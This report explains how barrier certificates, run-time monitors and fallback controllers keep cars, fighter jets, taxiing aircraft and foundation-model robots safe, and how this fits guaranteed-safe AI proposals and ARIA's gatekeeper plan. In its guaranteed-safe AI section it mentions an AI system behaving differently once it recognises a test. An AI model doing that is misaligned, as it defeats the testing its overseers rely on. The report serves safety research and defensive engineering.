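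Suppose a road sensor takes 0.5 s to recognise the wet surface while the car coasts at 20 m/s. The car covers 10 m in that time and then needs 40 m to stop, so the monitor must start at least 50 m from the wall. A monitor that starts at the edge of the dry-road safe set, 25 m from the wall, is too late. The filter already commands full braking there, so a fallback that also brakes can't help.

Monitors take time because single readings are noisy. Suppose the sensor gives 100 readings a second, each with a random error as large as the average difference between wet and dry roads. Averaging 36 readings, which takes 0.36 s, puts the alarm threshold three standard deviations from both the wet and the dry average. A monitor that runs continuously would still raise about 13 false alarms an hour on a dry road. Averaging 100 readings takes a full second and reduces this to about one false alarm in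 1,000 hours, but at 20 m/s the car travels another 13 m in the extra time. If the difference between wet and dry were half as large, both tests would take four times as long. As with repeated images of a pedestrian, averaging helps only if the errors are independent.

If the sensor reports a dry road, the car can safely continue to 25 m, provided that the sensor has seen the road all the way to the wall. If it reports a wet one, the fallback has to start braking at 40 m. A fallback whose proof assumes braking at 8 m/s² would wait until 25 m and crash exactly as the filter did. Other failures need other monitors and other fallbacks:

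| What has gone wrong | What could reveal it | What the fallback must do without |
|---|---|---|
| The road is wet | A road sensor, or a burst of hard braking | Braking at 8 m/s² |
| The camera always overstates the distance by 2 m | A different kind of sensor, such as radar | The camera's distance |
| The brakes respond 0.1 s late | Any ordinary braking | An instant response |
| The detector misses a pedestrian | A sensor without the same blind spot | The detector's list of obstacles |

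### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest operational record of the systems discussed here. The untrusted controller in this case is a human pilot. Auto GCAS protects F-16 pilots who are about to fly an undamaged jet into the ground, often because they are distracted or have passed out from the forces of a tight turn.

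Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines a jet's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, the software rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A jet diving at 45 degrees at 250 m/s loses about 450 m of height before a steady 5 g pull levels it out, and each second of delay adds nearly 180 m. Switching earlier would be safer, but pilots on low-level missions would face needless interventions. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision.

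Test crews flew 141 hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, before the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin, in an undated count, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

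These saves are good evidence that an automatic switch to a simple manoeuvre works in service. They don't give a success rate, which would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The conditions are also favourable, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, engineers know the F-16 well, and one manoeuvre works in most emergencies.

Auto GCAS predicts a collision from the current flight path. It isn't a barrier certificate, because it doesn't rely on a function h proved valid at every state. As Lockheed Martin describes it, the system checks whether the jet is about to hit the ground but, unlike ModelPlex, doesn't check whether the terrain map or the model of the jet is still right. Its record therefore supports Simplex-style switching based on a good model, but provides little evidence about detecting a bad one.

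### An aircraft that taxis by neural network

In a demonstration for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the untrusted part was a neural network that estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, so the aircraft could steer along it. For one such network, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

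Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the monitors that his team at the aerospace company Collins built around the network. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- **Satellite navigation.** This monitor adds up the velocity that GPS measures. The system normally prefers it.
- **Conventional computer vision.** This one finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
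- **Inertial sensors.** This one adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. It is the last resort.

The inertial monitor can bridge only short gaps because its position error grows over time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 1.5 m after 17. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system gives control back.

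As a fallback, the system slows or halts the aircraft, depending on how far off the centreline it predicts the aircraft will be. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft doesn't stop on a runway unnecessarily.

To test the monitors, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't say how many runs there were or whether they took place on an aircraft or in a simulator, so the demonstration shows that the design can contain a known defect but not how reliably.

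The team had software generate the logic that selects a monitor and chooses between slowing and halting, together with a proof that this logic meets its specification. This isn't a barrier certificate either, and the proof doesn't cover how the aircraft moves or how accurate the monitors are. But the design avoids two of the problems in the wet-road case. The monitors don't share the network's weaknesses, although the vision monitor may also work less well in bad light. And an aircraft can usually stop safely on the ground, though it can't in the air.

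Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. A painted line is easy to detect without a neural network, but an independent monitor for a task such as recognising pedestrians might need another large network, which would be just as hard to verify.

The demonstration followed a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It offers monitors and fallbacks as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time, and its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a neural flight controller.

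Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the revision's central requirement is to have, at every operating point, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid operation there. For the braking car, this rule sets a speed limit. If the car can see 25 m ahead and takes 0.5 s to recognise a wet road, it may drive at no more than 13.5 m/s, because at any higher speed the fallback can't always stop it in time.

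The standard also allows a person to be the fallback. After tests at a NASA research centre, Boeing (2025) described an automatic taxiing system in which pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings.

### Why monitor something that is guaranteed?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only after a proof that its actions are safe in a mathematical model of the world. Some of these proposals add a run-time monitor and a trusted backup system. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, considers monitoring an excellent idea, but argues that planning for it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

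He is right about anyone who claims unconditionally that the machine can't cause harm. But a barrier certificate shows only that the plant stays in the safe set if the premises hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. Similarly, a lift has both a rated load and an overload alarm. The alarm doesn't mean that the engineers doubt their calculation, which didn't cover an overloaded lift.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the overall claim weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. The original proof needed the model to be right at every moment. With a monitor, the model may fail, but only in ways the monitor can detect and slowly enough for the monitor and the fallback to react. Whether a particular machine meets these conditions is an empirical question.

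Suppose the road is wet on one approach in 10, and the monitor misses one wet road in 100. On one approach in 1,000, the car then relies on a proof that doesn't apply. The theorem gives neither the frequency of wet roads nor the monitor's miss rate. Engineers would need about 300 wet approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of wet roads.

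## Do such guarantees extend to robots run by foundation models?

Engineers can build a monitor for wet roads because they know that grip matters and have a formula for the stopping distance. A robot that tidies a kitchen must not spill water on a laptop or hand someone a knife blade-first, and nobody has a formula for either. Researchers increasingly run such robots with foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks.

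A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs how fast the gripper should move and turn and whether it should open or close. One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion weights and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to Barak Or's survey *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026). A learned world model predicts what will happen after a command. Its encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state.

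A safety filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so a policy with 7 billion weights is no harder to filter than a policy with one. The difficulty is in defining the filter's state, equations of motion and unsafe set. For the braking car, the state was a distance and a speed, the motion followed two short equations, and the unsafe set was defined by a wall. In the kitchen, the state is an image or a latent state that nobody can read, the equations of motion for a soft bag of sweets are a neural network, and the unsafe set is a matter of common sense. Three premises of the proof are therefore in doubt, and they are hard to test separately. For example, engineers can't measure the error in the learned equations without knowing the true state.

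### A collision filter behind the model

One way to avoid most of these problems is to guard only against collisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a barrier filter called AEGIS after an existing vision-language-action model. It works like this:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
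2. An object detector finds the carton in the image.
3. Two cameras turn that part of the scene into a cloud of points in space. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre as probable noise and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
5. A barrier filter, with h equal to the distance between the ellipsoids, corrects the model's command 20 times a second.

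Even a collision filter needs some information about the task. If it treated every object as an obstacle, it would keep the gripper away from the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, provided that the first four steps identify the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Only step 5 has a proof. They tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the robot's path:

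| Permitted movement | No collision, without filter | No collision, with filter | Task completed, without filter | Task completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves but doesn't turn | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and turns | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a large improvement for a filter that requires no retraining and takes less than half a millisecond per command. The filter also helped the robot complete its tasks, because without it the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But with full movement, the robot still hit something in 31% of episodes.

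Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on the first four steps. The vision-language model picked the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the program discarded too many points. For example, if a frying pan's handle accounts for less than a fifth of the points, step 3 may remove it entirely, so the ellipsoid covers only the rest of the pan. The rest of the arm can also hit things, because the filter constrains only the gripper.

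The researchers plot h during a run and take h staying positive as confirmation that the filter works. The plot does confirm that step 5 works, but the program calculates h from the estimated ellipsoids, so h could stay positive even if the gripper hit the pan's handle. In the same way, the braking car's log showed no violation when its camera overstated the distance.

In the longest tasks with full movement, the filter lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. A possible reason is that the filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones. Hu and colleagues observed that the model may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. In two tasks on a real arm, the unfiltered model hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but the researchers present these results in a video without success rates.

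*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a barrier filter only for training. While the robot collects data, the filter records the correction it would have made, but the robot carries out the model's own command. The model learns from the recorded corrections and then runs without a filter, so the barrier theorem doesn't cover the trained model.

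### Constraints written by a language model

A robot can hold a full cup over a laptop without touching anything, so a collision filter would not intervene. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn common-sense safety rules into barrier functions.

Their program first builds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects from 50 to 200 images. For each object, it then queries the language model GPT-4o several times about which positions, such as above, under or around the object, would be unsafe for whatever the robot is holding, and takes the majority answer. If the answer is "above the laptop", the program copies the laptop's points, moves the copies up beyond the robot's reach, and fits smooth, box-like shapes around all the points. The barrier function h is negative inside this column of air and positive outside it.

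The language model also selects which objects the robot should approach with extra care. Near those objects, the filter replaces αh with a smaller function of h, so the gripper approaches more slowly. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced h² with h²/4, which cut the permitted approach rate to a quarter.

People then steered a real arm by remote control, five times for each combination of scene and held object. These are some of the average shares of time in which the arm violated a constraint:

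| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in all 40 runs. It also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

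These zeros show that the filter enforces its list of constraints on a real robot, but not that the list is right, because the researchers counted violations against the constraints the language model had produced. They checked the list separately, on a test set of more than 50 constraints. The language model found 99% of the constraints it should have found, but only 60% of those it produced were correct. With a simpler prompt that asked for everything at once, the figures were 78% and 29%.

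It makes sense to accept many needless constraints, because they only take away space, while a missing one endangers the laptop. But if a scene requires 10 constraints and the language model misses each with a probability of 1%, it misses at least one in about 10% of scenes. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the model may identify fewer than 99% of the required constraints in an unfamiliar kitchen. The filter has no inequality for a constraint that isn't on the list, just as it has none for a pedestrian that the detector misses.

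One constraint, on tilting the cup, is only a penalty, because a strict limit could leave the filter without an acceptable command. The penalty reduced the gripper's median turning speed by 75% compared with holding a dry sponge, but the proof doesn't rule out tilting, which is the most direct way to spill water.

Language models are also slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common setup in which a barrier filter corrects every command, while language models update the rules about once a second. A gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 50 cm between updates. Brunke and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nothing in the scene moves unless the robot moves it. If someone puts a phone on the table after the program has built its map, the filter doesn't protect the phone.

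### When the constraint holds and the harm still happens

If the language model's list is complete, the map is exact and the filter works perfectly, the gripper never enters the column of air above the laptop. But the robot can still tip the cup over next to the laptop, and the water can run across the table into the keyboard. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the gripper's position and uses a model of the physical system that doesn't include water.

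The sixth premise, that the unsafe set captures the harm, fails here. The repairs for other premises don't help. A robust filter could make the column 5 cm wider to allow for errors in the map, but the water would still reach the laptop. A run-time monitor wouldn't raise an alarm, because the gripper moves exactly as the model predicts.

AEGIS has a similar gap. The ellipsoid around the gripper extends at most 12 cm from its centre, so a long kitchen knife in the gripper would stick out of it. The knife could hit the milk carton even if the gripper stayed clear of it, as guaranteed. A barrier function that depends only on the gripper's position also can't distinguish a knife offered handle first from one offered blade first. An engineer who thinks of this can make h depend on the blade's direction too. Anyone who can describe a harm precisely enough can turn it into a constraint, but each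 new constraint makes it more likely that no command satisfies all of them.

Harms that nobody has thought of are the harder problem, and the 99% figure doesn't cover them. Brunke and colleagues compared the language model's list with constraints that people had written, so a danger absent from both wouldn't count as a miss.

Users may find it easier to show a robot a harmful situation than to define one with a formula. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user provide a picture of a situation to avoid, and a learned filter steers the robot away from it. However, this method relies on a neural network to determine which other situations resemble the picture.

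### A safe set learned from examples

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a filter entirely from examples. Their robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Equations for a soft bag of loose sweets would be extremely hard to write, and the cameras can't see where the sweets are inside it.

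1. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs with the arm and the bag. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled some sweets.
2. They trained a world model on these recordings. Its latent state has about 98,000 numbers, while the car's state had two.
3. They labelled the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to be negative for latent states z with spilled sweets and positive for the others.
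4. They trained another network to approximate a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any command can achieve },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after the command.

V is the lowest value ℓ will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. The car's stopping-distance barrier has the same structure, since it equals the smallest clearance during full braking. A negative V means a spill is unavoidable, even if the image still looks fine. In a simulated test with toppling blocks, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and ℓ did so only at step 28, when they had fallen.

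The filter feeds the policy's command into the world model and passes the command on if the predicted V stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, it sends the command with the highest predicted V.

In a simulated driving task, the researchers could calculate the true V and compare the learned one with it. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the latent filter's commands kept the car safe in 240. A version that learned V from the true state kept it safe in 246, so working from images made the filter only slightly less safe in this simple task.

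For the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy that lifts the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one Skittle fell out. If the filter made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur by chance only about once in 75 comparisons, so the filter almost certainly helped. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The encoder may have recognised them as bags of sweets, but the world model had never learned how such bags move.

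If someone could solve the equation for V exactly, the resulting filter would provably avoid spills in the world model. Whether it avoided spills from the real bag would still depend on the learned networks. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong. Of the three designs, this one handles the subtlest harm but has the weakest guarantee.

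### When the world model invents an escape

Many accidents are missing from a world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no examples of the car entering a certain forbidden area, and the world model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions can learn to approve commands that lead into danger.

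Their repair, UNISafe, measures how much several networks disagree, as ATOM-CBF did, but UNISafe's networks predict the next latent state. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the situation as a failure, just like a spill. It does this by replacing ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. The robot then avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

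They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Completed safely | Ran out of time | Share of commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but the arm still failed in one in five runs. A version that measured uncertainty differently failed in 18% of runs but ran out of time in 28%.

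Conformal prediction gives the method a proven bound on false alarms. With a chosen probability, a run that resembles the training data will trigger few warnings about unfamiliar situations. The bound doesn't limit the chance that the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, which someone standing next to the robot would want to know. Seo and colleagues state that the bound applies to one component, not to the safety of the whole system, and that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

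*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious the filter is during operation. It compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder produces from the next image. If they differ by a lot, the filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and acts on the one with the lowest V. The paper proves how often, over a finite run, this range is wide enough to cover the prediction error. However, the comparison can't reveal the encoder's own mistakes. If the encoder never detects that the bag is open, the two latent states can match even while the sweets fall out.

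### What the encoder leaves out

A filter that works on latent states can't distinguish two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) says the barrier function would need two margins for a proof about latent states to carry over to the real robot. One, from a 2025 theorem by Lutkus and colleagues, is proportional to the error of the learned dynamics. The other covers the largest possible difference in safety between states that share a latent state.

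Suppose the encoder produces the same latent state whether a cup is 20 or 30 cm from the edge of a table. If the certificate assumes 30 cm, it needs an extra margin of 10 cm. If the encoder also merges full and empty cups, the filter has to treat every cup as full. So a theorem connects the learned filter to the real robot, but engineers need the true state to calculate either margin, and they used images to avoid needing it.

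Mootz and colleagues work with recorded actions, each labelled safe or dangerous according to what happened. They group actions that have similar latent states and commands. Suppose 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a group with a dangerous one. A filter that makes a single decision per group must refuse those 300 to stop every dangerous action, so it refuses at least 30% of safe actions, however well engineers design the rest of it.

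An ordinary world model's encoder is trained to predict and may discard details that matter for safety. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three remedies: a safety classifier added to an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder confused safe and dangerous actions least often, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. But no encoder can recover what the camera doesn't record. For example, a hot pan and a cold one can look identical. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows in experiments that latent filters can produce unsafe policies when the latent state lacks the feature that determines safety.

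Conformal prediction can also limit how often the filter accepts a dangerous action, whichever encoder it uses. Engineers need at least 99 recorded dangerous actions that none of the networks trained on for a limit of 1%, and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%. Like the earlier bounds from samples, this limit applies to one action at a time and requires future dangerous actions to resemble the recorded ones. Refusing an action is safe only if the backup controller can keep the robot safe.

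### Which checks does a robot need?

Or's survey reviews eleven lines of research on deciding whether a robot should carry out a command that a foundation model proposes. According to Or, none provides a complete check. Barrier filters are a strong tool for physical safety, but they depend on a valid state estimate and don't check whether the command makes sense or whether site rules allow it. They also need commands in a form that fits the equations, while a foundation model may output a plan, a list of waypoints or code.

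One of the survey's examples is a warehouse robot told to "move to the target pallet". The robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a margin of 20 cm, it needs 95 cm to stop. Something blocks the sensors' view, so only 80 cm are reliably clear, but an outdated map shows an open aisle. A program that screens instructions for harm finds none, and a collision filter that relies on the map allows the speed. Both work as designed, but the robot still drives into an unchecked area.

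Or calls this a silent failure and proposes that a robot should act only after seven checks. They cover the meaning of the command, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, the site's rules, the fallback and the record kept for later investigation. The additional checks would catch the outdated map but would also refuse some good commands. If each of the seven wrongly refuses 2% of good commands, independently of the others, together they refuse about 13%.

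The survey covers published research, not what companies run on their robots, and Or wrote it as chief executive of the company STATE16. The individual results are often impressive. For example, RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic, cut the rate of unsafe actions from 92% to below 2.5%. But the studies measure different things, such as completed tasks, blocked attacks or faulty predictions, and Or finds no common measure of how often a system correctly decides whether a command is safe to carry out.

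## What part do certificates play in guaranteed-safe AI proposals?

Guaranteed-safe AI proposals would extend proofs like the braking car's to AI systems in general. The term comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper's eight examples include a self-driving car and a household robot, but also a medical adviser and a system that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures and an AI system might behave differently once it recognises a test. They want proofs of safety instead, and a barrier certificate is a small working example of one.

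### The framework

A guaranteed-safe system has three core components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It may instead prove a limit on the probability of a violation.

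Dalrymple and colleagues add a deployment layer around these components. A run-time monitor looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system takes over if it finds any, since nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller in the middle of a journey. All of this has a counterpart in barrier methods:

| Part of the framework | In a barrier proof | For the car and the wall |
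|---|---|---|
| World model | The nominal model and the set of permitted disturbances | Distance falls at rate v, speed falls at rate u, and the brakes deliver at most 8 m/s² |
| Safety specification | The unsafe set | The car never hits the wall |
| Verifier | A check that the barrier condition holds at every state, with h as the certificate | The algebra showing that full braking keeps h constant |
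| Monitoring | The run-time monitor | A sensor that detects a wet road |
| Backup system | The fallback controller | Full braking that starts early enough for a wet road |

Neither the framework nor a safety filter depends on how the AI works inside. Engineers can verify a fixed policy once, before deployment, or have a filter verify each command as it arises. Dalrymple and colleagues count both approaches as guaranteed-safe AI.

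Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should be a sound over-approximation, allowing every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. A model in which full braking gives a deceleration anywhere from 5 to 9 m/s² over-approximates the car on wet and dry roads, but not on ice. A proof for such a model also covers the real car, because the verifier has checked everything the car can do. The drawback is that the car must always start braking early enough for a wet road.

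The model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, engineers can give each possibility a probability, such as a 10% chance of a wet road. Under Knightian uncertainty, they know the possibilities but not the probabilities, so the proof must hold for all of them. A standard barrier certificate handles the Knightian kind, since its inequality must hold for every disturbance in a fixed set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. For example, the model would allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do.

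For the Bayesian kind, engineers can use a supermartingale, a function M of the state whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. If M is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of M at the start. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, plays fair games and can't borrow. The chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1%, because otherwise the gambler could plan to stop at £100 and expect to end up with more than £1. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas's bound for random disturbances works this way.

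### Barrier methods on the framework's scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 and verifiers from level 0 to level 10, by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. They don't place barrier methods on these scales, so the placements below are this report's interpretation.

| Level | World model | Closest example from the systems discussed so far |
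|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A vision-language-action model without a filter |
| 1 | A machine-learned black-box simulator | The learned filter for the bag of Skittles |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | No close match |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The equations for the car and the wall |
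| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | None |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | None |

The nominal models in most barrier proofs fit level 3, because engineers write the equations by hand and anyone in the field can check them. Barrier proofs cannot reach level 5, because nobody can calculate dh/dt without equations. A filter that adds a learned correction to known equations, like the neural barrier, combines levels 1 and 3, which the framework allows.

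Dalrymple and colleagues rate hand-made models more generously, at level 4 or 5, and mention work on self-driving cars by Ivanov and colleagues. But their definition of level 4 requires a formal proof that the model follows soundly from physics, and nobody has derived the figure of 8 m/s² from the physics of rubber and asphalt. Even that derivation wouldn't be enough, because no law of physics determines whether the road is wet today. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity. A perfect model of physics can't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

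On the verifier scale, barrier methods do much better:

- **Level 10** requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The car's proof takes a few lines of algebra.
- **Level 9** requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that the probability is zero counts. Zhao and colleagues' neural certificates reach this level once the solver has checked them. Nobody needs to understand the networks, only to trust the program that does the checking.
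- **Level 8** requires a formula for how much of the state space the verifier has covered so far. The method of checking a network one box of states at a time fits here if engineers stop it early. They then know which boxes remain, but not how likely the car is to enter them.
- **Levels 1 to 5** cover various kinds of testing. A learned certificate belongs here if engineers have tried it only at sample states.

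Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Many barrier proofs meet this requirement, but a high verifier level can't make up for a low world-model level. Ivanov and colleagues had a level 9 proof for their racing-car networks, but the real car crashed because the sensor model left out reflections.

A third scale ranks safety specifications from 0 to 7. The car's unsafe set fits level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. The rule "never enter a state with spilled sweets" fits level 4 if a neural network is left to recognise the spill. A level 7 specification would encode everything people want in every context. Under the framework, specifications should also reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, whereas in barrier methods an engineer normally chooses the unsafe set.

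### When the model is wrong now and then

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for imperfect models. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification for n time steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε.
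2. If it has been right so far, it is also right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for being right at all n steps.
4. If the model is right at every step, the plant does only what the model allows, so the proof applies.

A filter that runs 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour. If the model is wrong once in 100,000 steps (ε = 10⁻⁵), the rule guarantees safety for the hour with a probability of 0.99999³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 3%. A 99% guarantee requires an ε of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one model error in 100 hours.

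| ε | Guarantee for a minute | Guarantee for an hour | Guarantee for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 2.7% | practically 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.4% | 70% | 0.02% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.94% | 96% | 42% |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.98% | 99% | 79% |

A barrier certificate covers unlimited time in its own model, but with any fixed ε above zero, the real-world guarantee shrinks towards nothing the longer the system runs.

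These figures are lower bounds on safety. A model error doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and a robust barrier can tolerate small errors. Engineers can also reduce ε by making the model account for more conditions, such as weaker braking on a wet road.

In step 2, ε must limit the risk at each step, given that the model has been right until then. A limit on the average risk over all steps isn't enough. Suppose the car's computer restarts exactly once an hour, at a random moment, and the model doesn't allow for restarts. The average risk per step is 1 in 360,000, which gives a guarantee of 37% in the formula. But the model is certain to fail during the hour, so the true guarantee is 0%. The condition in step 2 rules this case out, because if the computer hasn't restarted before the last step, it is certain to restart then.

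If errors come in clusters, the rule is far too pessimistic. Suppose the road is wet throughout 1 in 100 hour-long journeys, and the model is always right on the others. The proof then covers 99% of journeys. But the model has a 1% chance of being wrong at the first step, so ε is 1%, and the formula gives practically zero. For errors like this, engineers should count the risk per journey.

The value of ε also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the plant visits, as with the slippery strip in the warehouse.

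To show with 95% confidence that ε is no more than 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, engineers would need about 107 million independent steps without a model error, or about 300 hours of driving. They would need the same 300 hours to show, without a proof, that the car crashes in at most 1% of one-hour drives. So the proof doesn't reduce testing for a single policy, but it does when engineers retrain the policy, provided that their limit on ε holds for the states the new policy visits.

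Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period makes each guarantee stronger, but the risks still add up. Twenty-four one-hour deployments, each with a 99% chance of staying safe, give the same 79% chance as a single day-long deployment. Limiting the time helps only if engineers use each break to check whether the model is still accurate.

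### ARIA's plan for physical systems

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to build such systems in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was a lead author of the framework paper. His original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and keeps them within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or running clinical trials.

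The programme had three parts. The first would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second would train AI systems to help write the models, search for proofs and produce controllers that are easy to verify. The third would apply the results to critical cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.

Dalrymple lists barrier certificates first among the proofs that the programme might use. He wants a simple, trusted program to be able to check any certificate, however it was found. An untrusted AI can then do the difficult search for the barrier function h, since a wrong h fails the check. The plan also describes one way to verify actions during operation, called black-box Simplex, which keeps a safe backup plan.

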